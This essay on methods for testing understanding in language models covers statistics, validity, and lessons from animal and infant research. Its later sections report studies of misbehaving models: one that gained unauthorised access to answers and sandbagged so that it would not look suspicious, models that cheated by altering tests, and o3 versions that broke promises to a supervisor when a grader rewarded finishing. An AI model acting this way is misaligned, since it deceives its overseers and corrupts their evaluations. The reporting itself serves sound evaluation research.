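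*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a test of 250 school maths problems, each given in ten languages. Allowing for the repeated problems made the margin of error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions gave only as much precision as about 700 independent ones. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for the shared passages made the margin three times as large.

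The usual formula for the margin of error is also unsuitable for small tests. For a proportion *p* from *n* questions, it gives a 95% range of *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 17 out of 20, this is 69% to 101%, although a score can't exceed 100%. For 20 out of 20, it is 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives 64% to 95% for 17 out of 20 and 84% to 100% for a perfect score. In their simulations, the usual 95% range contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions.

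Variants still help show whether success depends on the wording. As with the puzzles that had ten test grids each, an average does not show whether a system is reliable on some questions or erratic on all of them. With five wordings of each probe, a system that averages 60% might get all five right on 60% of the probes, or on only about 8% if each answer independently has a 60% chance of being right.

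Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* that Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average on a set of general-knowledge questions. Llama 3 scored 10.0 points higher when a model had to get all five wordings of a question right, but 9.3 points lower when it needed to get only one right. In most of their comparisons, rewording a question changed whether the answer was right more often than repeating it in the same words did. A tester should therefore report how many probes a system got right in every wording, as well as the average.

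### Misleading failures and passes

A false negative is a result that makes a system seem not to understand when it does, and a false positive is the reverse. The table lists common causes.

| Cause | Likely error | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording | False negative | People who know the subject fail or disagree | Rewrite the question and test it on people again |
| Refusal | False negative | The system declines to answer | Ask a neutral version and report refusals separately |
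| Awkward format | False negative | The reasoning is right but the final answer is not | Ask for the same answer in a simpler form |
| Strict grader | False negative | People accept answers that the grader rejected | Measure the grader's errors and correct for them |
| Leaked question | False positive | The score falls on new questions of equal difficulty | Use unpublished questions |
| Lenient grader | False positive | The grader accepts answers written to be wrong | Require stricter agreement or use people |
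| Cue | False positive | The system succeeds without the information it needs | Remove the cue, or make it point to the wrong answer |

False negatives are common even in well-known tests. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that on most of the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) it examined, bad questions or wrong answer keys caused most of the models' recorded errors. On one benchmark, the average number of errors fell from 56.2 to 9.9 after the researchers cleaned up the questions. Goldberg and colleagues re-marked the models' longer answers from the earlier study and judged that the original graders had marked 25% of them ungenerously or wrongly. They also found that Llama 2 70B gave the expected answer a higher probability than the alternative on every puzzle, although it had done much worse when it had to state its answer.

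Leaks push scores up instead. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found signs of leaks for 13.8% of the questions in a popular knowledge test, and rewording the questions lowered models' accuracy by 7.0 points on average. According to *BenchMarker* (2026), models tend to score higher on leaked questions and lower on badly written ones. In a test with both faults, these effects could therefore offset each other and produce a believable score.

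A tester who reviews only the wrong answers will find excuses for some of them, and the score can only rise. The right answers need the same scrutiny, ideally from someone who doesn't know which explanation each answer supports.

The remaining failures are more informative when the tester reports them by kind. If a system's three wrong answers all concern salt water, it may have missed the role of density, which is much more worrying than three unrelated slips in arithmetic. The kinds of mistake can also distinguish a system from people who score similarly. *CogBattery* (2026) compares models with published human results on 13 kinds of psychological task and notes that a model can show the same overall effect as people, such as a bias in decisions, without making the same errors.

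### Whether a test measures what it names

A carefully scored test can still measure something other than the ability it is named for. For example, questions about ice might mostly measure arithmetic. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of disputed or unclear ideas. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, 32.4% included a comparison with people, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. The reviewers agreed only moderately with each other, with chance-corrected agreement averaging 0.52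 on 46 papers that two people reviewed, so the exact percentages are uncertain. They also may not describe more recent benchmarks.

Bean and colleagues consider the GSM8K problem set a generally valid test of school maths, although leaks have probably raised scores. It is weaker evidence of general logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. They suggest testing these skills separately, so that a model that reasons well but calculates badly does not appear to reason badly.

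Comparing scores across tests can also help show what a test measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of the same ability should give related results (convergent validity), while tests of different abilities should be distinguishable (discriminant validity). If the ice probes measure a grasp of floating, systems that do well on them should also do well on questions about boats and balloons. If scores on the probes are just as closely related to scores on long division, the probes may be measuring arithmetic or general ability.

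### Conclusions a tester can write

The conclusion should go no further than the evidence. It should also name the version of the system tested and say whether that system could search the web or use other tools.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "The system answered 17 of these 20 probes correctly." | A checked answer key and reliable marking |
| "Recall is excluded for these questions." | New questions whose answers the system could not have seen or looked up, and which differ enough from published ones that a stock answer would fail |
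| "Understanding explains these answers better than the cues we tested." | Predictions fixed beforehand, control questions, and a likelihood ratio that allows for related questions |
| "The system has a consistent view of this matter and revises it on evidence." | Related questions in separate conversations, with strong, weak, irrelevant and withdrawn evidence |
| "Answers across this subject behave as a grasp of it would." | All of the above on a random sample of topics from the whole subject, with results from people who know it and an account of the failures |

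A tester who has asked only about melting ice cannot draw a conclusion about floating objects in general, however high the score, because the subject also includes ships, submarines, balloons and liquids that don't mix. If the tester chooses topics at random from a list like this, they can estimate how the system would do on the rest of the list, just as they can with randomly chosen questions in general conversation.

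Negative conclusions need the same care. To conclude that the system relies on the word "stone", the tester needs evidence that changing the word changes the system's answers when the physics stays the same. If the system fails for no reason the tester can identify, the tester should conclude that it did not show a grasp of this subject under these conditions. If it scores 15 or 16 out of 20, the tester should report that the test did not distinguish between the explanations, and then ask more questions.

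## How such a test compares with experiments on animals and physical systems

Physicists infer an electron's charge, and animal psychologists infer what a pigeon knows, from behaviour under conditions they have arranged, because they cannot observe either directly. Testing a language model for understanding works in the same way, with some advantages over both kinds of experiment and some difficulties that neither has.

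### What an experimenter can control

| Aim | Physical system | Animal or infant | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary one factor | Usually possible with care | Harder, because a new object or scene often differs in several ways | Easy to change one word, though the change may have side effects |
| Repeat from the same starting state | A fresh sample is nearly identical | Impossible, because the subject remembers, tires and grows | Nearly exact, by starting a new conversation |
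| Keep the subject ignorant of the hypothesis | Unnecessary | The subject can't know the hypothesis but can pick up cues from people | Difficult, because the model may have read about the test |
| Intervene inside | Often possible | Ethics limits this in animals and almost rules it out in infants | Possible for anyone who has the weights |

A language model can answer the same question thousands of times in a day with no memory of earlier attempts, which is a great advantage. By contrast, in the larger of two experiments in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (Scarf, Imuta and colleagues, 2012), 48 infants made one choice each, and another 15 had to be excluded, mostly because they did not finish the session.

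Animal researchers need special designs to get round differences between subjects. *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations*, a paper by Rane and colleagues, gives the example of Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a tone after repeatedly hearing it with food. The dogs may have linked the tone with food, or dogs may just salivate more after several feedings. A second dog that got only food would be a poor comparison, because it might naturally salivate more or less than the first. Playing each dog two tones and pairing only one with food is a better test. Researchers can make the same kind of comparison with a language model by starting two new conversations, neither of which can affect the other.

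A thousand conversations with one model still test only one subject. They can measure that model's behaviour very precisely but do not show whether other models behave the same way.

Some things are harder to do with models than with animals or physical systems. A question about ice loses much of its value as a test once someone has published it, whereas ice melts the same way however often it is described. Once a test becomes well known, developers also have a reason to train their models on similar questions, while nobody breeds pigeons to do well in a particular experiment. A model can also become unavailable, as GPT-4.5 did before Jones and Bergen ran their longer Turing tests.

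### When a prediction fails

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. The prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as the assumption that the instruments work. If the prediction fails, either the hypothesis or one of these assumptions must be false, but we cannot tell which by logic alone.

To predict that a system which understands floating will get the stone-in-the-ice question right, a tester must also assume that the system will read the question as intended, can answer in the required form, and will try to answer correctly.

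Suppose the tester thinks there is a 70% chance that the system understands floating and, independently, an 80% chance that it will read the question as meant. Suppose also that it will answer correctly only if both are true. If it gives a wrong answer, the chance that it understands falls to

(0.7 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.32.

If the tester had first checked enough to be 99% sure that the system would read the question properly, the same wrong answer would reduce the chance to about 2%. A failure is much stronger evidence once the tester has checked the assumptions.

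Physicists deal with this by testing their assumptions separately and repeating the measurement with other equipment. In 2011, particles called neutrinos seemed to reach the OPERA experiment in Italy from Switzerland about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The result conflicted with the theory of relativity, but it also depended on the timing equipment. The team later found a loose fibre-optic cable that largely explained the discrepancy, and measurements with other detectors in the same laboratory showed no sign that neutrinos travelled faster than light.

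Blaming an assumption is reasonable only if the new explanation can be tested too. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following its predicted path. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory of gravity and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain this, and observers found Neptune there in 1846. He later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. Someone who says that a model failed only because it misread the question should be able to write a clearer version that the model answers correctly.

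Psychologists often change the task. Voudouris and colleagues describe experiments in which a researcher hid a reward in a container, moved the container out of a dog's sight, left the reward in a new place and showed the dog the empty container. The dogs often failed to find the reward, and researchers concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the container distracted the dogs, and several other tasks suggest that they can keep track of hidden objects.

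### Infants who seemed to prefer a helper

A long dispute about infants shows how hard it can be to tell a failed hypothesis from a failed assumption. In 2007, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed 6- and 10-month-old infants a puppet play in which a wooden shape with large eyes tried to climb a hill. In one scene a "helper" pushed the climber up, and in another a "hinderer" pushed it down. Given a choice between the two, most infants reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that infants judge others by how they treat third parties.

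Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top, but not when the hinderer pushed it down. The infants might simply have liked the bouncing, so the team repeated the play with 10-month-olds and changed when the climber bounced.

| When the climber bounced | Prediction if infants prefer helpers | Prediction if infants like bouncing | Infants who chose the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
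| At the top, after help | Helper | Helper | 12 of 16 |
| At the bottom, after hindrance | Helper | Hinderer | 4 of 16 |
| In both places | Helper | No preference | 8 of 16 |

The results fit the bouncing explanation in all three conditions. In a smaller experiment without any bouncing, seven of eight infants preferred a neutral character to the helper, perhaps because they disliked seeing the helper collide with the climber. The parents in that experiment kept their eyes closed while their infants chose, and the experimenter holding the tray did not know which shape was the helper. Without these precautions, the adults might have given the answer away, as people did with the horse Clever Hans.

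Hamlin questioned the auxiliary assumption that infants could see the climber was trying to get up the hill. The play tests whether infants like helpers only if they see this, and small differences in the new version may have hidden it. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) tested bouncing against a social cue and concluded that infants preferred the helper when the climber looked towards its goal.

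This defence also implied that the preference should return when researchers staged the play properly. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, followed detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), a study across 37 laboratories, also found no significant preference. It concluded that the effect in the hill play is weaker than people had thought, develops later or does not exist.

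Whether infants prefer helpers remains an open question. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* found a preference using a different play, about a ball, and measured where infants looked instead of what they reached for. The paper suggests that looking may be a more sensitive measure and that the ball play may produce a larger effect.

The bouncing explanation needs the same scrutiny, since it is based on small groups of infants. If 12 of 16 infants choose the helper, the share of all infants who would do so could plausibly be anywhere from just over half to about 90%. A tester could give a language model a written version of the play thousands of times, with the bounce in different places. But the model's training text may have included accounts of the dispute, so the characters and the setting would have to be new.

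### Lessons from research on babies and animals

Mitchell argues that AI researchers should learn from disputes like this one, in which scientists keep testing one another's explanations. Mitchell's *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models* appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2026. A written version of a talk at the NeurIPS conference, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, explains the six principles:

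1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in other things. An expression that looks like a smile on a monkey is a sign of terror.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design control experiments for other ways of producing the same behaviour.
3. Vary the questions to see whether the ability is robust and general.
4. Be curious about how the subject produces its answers.
5. Distinguish what the subject did from what it is able to do.
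6. Analyse the failures, and value negative results.

For the third principle, Mitchell describes work with Martha Lewis on puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *pqrs* change to?" They made up new alphabets, with some letters in a different order or with symbols instead of letters. People did about as well as with the usual alphabet, but the GPT models, which are now old, did much worse.

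Rane and colleagues propose five principles, which largely agree with Mitchell's, and give examples from animals. In a 1967 experiment, chimpanzees saw a picture and then had to pick the matching one from several. They were right more than 90% of the time, but control tests showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about which picture to choose in which situation, rather than learning to look for a match.

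The number of pictures used in training can also change how an animal solves a problem. Pigeons trained on a matching task with only 24 pictures memorised the answers, while pigeons trained on the same task with as many as 768 learned the general rule. If language models are similar, a high score on a small family of questions could come from memory, even in a system that can learn the rule.

Ruling out one shortcut can create another. When Brannon and Terrace tested whether macaques could judge the number of shapes in a picture, they had to prevent the monkeys from using the total area of the shapes. But when the total area was kept the same, pictures with more shapes had smaller ones, so the monkeys could have used the size of each shape instead. The researchers used seven sets of pictures, each designed to rule out a different way to succeed without judging number.

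Rane and colleagues also recommend Morgan's canon, a rule that researchers should not explain behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one would do. The rule is harder to apply to language models, because they can easily memorise hundreds of answers, which is difficult for a person. It is therefore not obvious whether memorisation or understanding is the simpler explanation. The pigeon experiments are a better guide, because the researchers changed the task and so found out which method the birds were using.

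They also suggest calling an ability "functional" when the behaviour is there but the process behind it is unknown. Adult meerkats give young pups injured prey, and do so less as the pups grow. Biologists can call this functional teaching without claiming that the adults know what a pup has yet to learn. Similarly, a tester could report that a machine has a "functional understanding" of floating.

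The paper considers the objection that language models are too unlike animals for methods from animal research to help, since the models depend on language and train on vast amounts of text. It replies that animals also differ greatly from one another, and the same methods have worked across them. That seems right for the design of experiments, but knowing how a pigeon solves a problem is of little help in understanding how a model solves it.

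### Subjects that recognise a test

People often behave differently when they know that someone is studying them. In 1962 the psychologist Martin Orne described volunteers who spent hours adding up numbers and tearing up each sheet as they finished it, apparently because they assumed that the experiment had a purpose. So psychologists sometimes hide the purpose of a study and ask participants afterwards what they thought it was about.

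Hiding a test's purpose from a language model is difficult because models can often detect when they are being evaluated (Needham et al., 2025).

A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested matters less for a test of knowledge than for a test of honesty, because recognising that a question about ice is a test does not supply the answer. But a model might infer that an examiner who mentions a stone expects something other than the usual answer, and it might keep to its answer under pressure only when it recognises that the examiner is testing whether it gives in.

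A model may also do worse on purpose. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic report on a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the right answers. The model then submitted a deliberately poorer solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A tester who saw only the score would have underestimated what the model could produce with those answers.

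### Training beliefs into a model

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI wanted to know why models behave well. In later training, often called reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores the model's output. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which the researchers call "reward-seeking". The two kinds of model act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

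To separate them, the researchers had to make the grader and the developers want different things. They could have described the conflict in a conversation, but a model might disbelieve the description or treat it as a test. In their trials, one model chose what users wanted because it expected graders to reward that choice, and another decided that the grader's stated preference was a trap.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's summary, describes how they instead trained the beliefs into the model. They wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and textbook passages, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In one version, for example, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones, while the other version reversed these preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the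 copies had no such descriptions to imitate. The researchers then had both copies write code and compared the styles of the results.

Training only one party's preference into a model had not worked. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European law required a certain style. It adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law. Its belief about the law had changed its behaviour, but it was still trying to please the leadership. Giving the two parties opposite preferences removed this ambiguity.

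If *R*₁ is the share of answers that use double quotation marks when the grader prefers them, and *R*₂ is the share when the other party does, the measure is

gap = ln(*R*₁ / (1 − *R*₁)) − ln(*R*₂ / (1 − *R*₂)).

A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader. The logarithms let us compare common habits with rare ones, since a habit that already appears in 98% of answers can rise by only two percentage points.

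Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model's training rather than the measurement. This is Duhem's problem again, but their explanation has some independent support. The original model already favoured the grader, other checks showed that the training had worked least well on this model, and its results had still moved towards users.

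A further check used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by altering the tests. As they learned to cheat, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model, but only from 2 to 15 for the other.

The team then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version to cover every pair of parties and three features of coding style. Later versions sided more with the grader. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

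The team also trained an early and a late version to believe either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish a programming task. The table shows how often each model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
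|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

By the formula above, the gap is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. Before it trained on the documents, the late version already broke the promise nearly as often. The main change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which made the late version keep its promise most of the time.

This is strong evidence that the late version's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader's preferences. However, the evidence comes from a single training run, and mostly from short tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. If the method found no gap in a new model, the researchers could not be sure whether the beliefs had no effect on its behaviour or the model had failed to absorb or recall them.

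The experiment studied motives, but a similar one could test understanding. A tester could train one copy of a model on documents about an invented liquid that does not mix with water and has a density of 1.10 g/cm³, and a second copy on documents that give the density as 0.95 g/cm³. The tester would then ask each copy how the level in a container changes when a 180 g block of ice floating in the liquid melts. With the denser liquid, the level should rise as if 16 cm³ had been added. With the lighter one, it should fall as if 9 cm³ had been removed. The question would not mention density, so a copy could answer correctly only by recalling the density and seeing why it matters, or by a lucky guess.

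### Whether the evidence has to come from inside

Changing a model's beliefs requires access to its weights, but Højmark and colleagues still measured the result by what the model did. People who accept Block's argument would say that no amount of behavioural evidence is enough in principle, because a machine with stored answers could behave the same way. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly argues that very different systems can produce the same output, so good output is only part of the case for saying that a system has a human-like ability. It also proposes building systems that match the output but plainly lack the ability, to show that the ability cannot be inferred from the output.

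Others define an ability by what a system can reliably do. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model succeeds across a family of simple ordering problems. A model that solves more of them than before but still fails on some parts of the family has improved without meeting the standard. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites Harding and Sharadin's definition, under which a model can do something if it would reliably succeed under suitable conditions when it "tries". Success must also not be a coincidence, which excludes memorised answers.

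For many practical purposes, the second approach is enough. A school that wants a system to answer pupils' questions about floating needs to know whether the system will answer new questions correctly. If it has already answered a well-chosen range of new questions correctly, learning how it represents density would add little. Block's argument still applies to the different question of whether the system really understands what it tells the pupils.

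It is harder to judge from outside whether a model "tries". If a model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour, more questions of the same kind may only produce more adjusted answers. Evidence from inside the model can then help. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was taking account of a grader in about 5% of a sample of training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. In another model, Claude Fable 5, suppressing the activity that represented the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its scores in training.

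Evidence from a model's internal activity also depends on auxiliary assumptions. Activity that seems to represent a grader might instead represent difficult tasks, or computer code in general. To find out, researchers have to vary the tasks and see when the activity appears, then change the activity and see how the model's behaviour changes.
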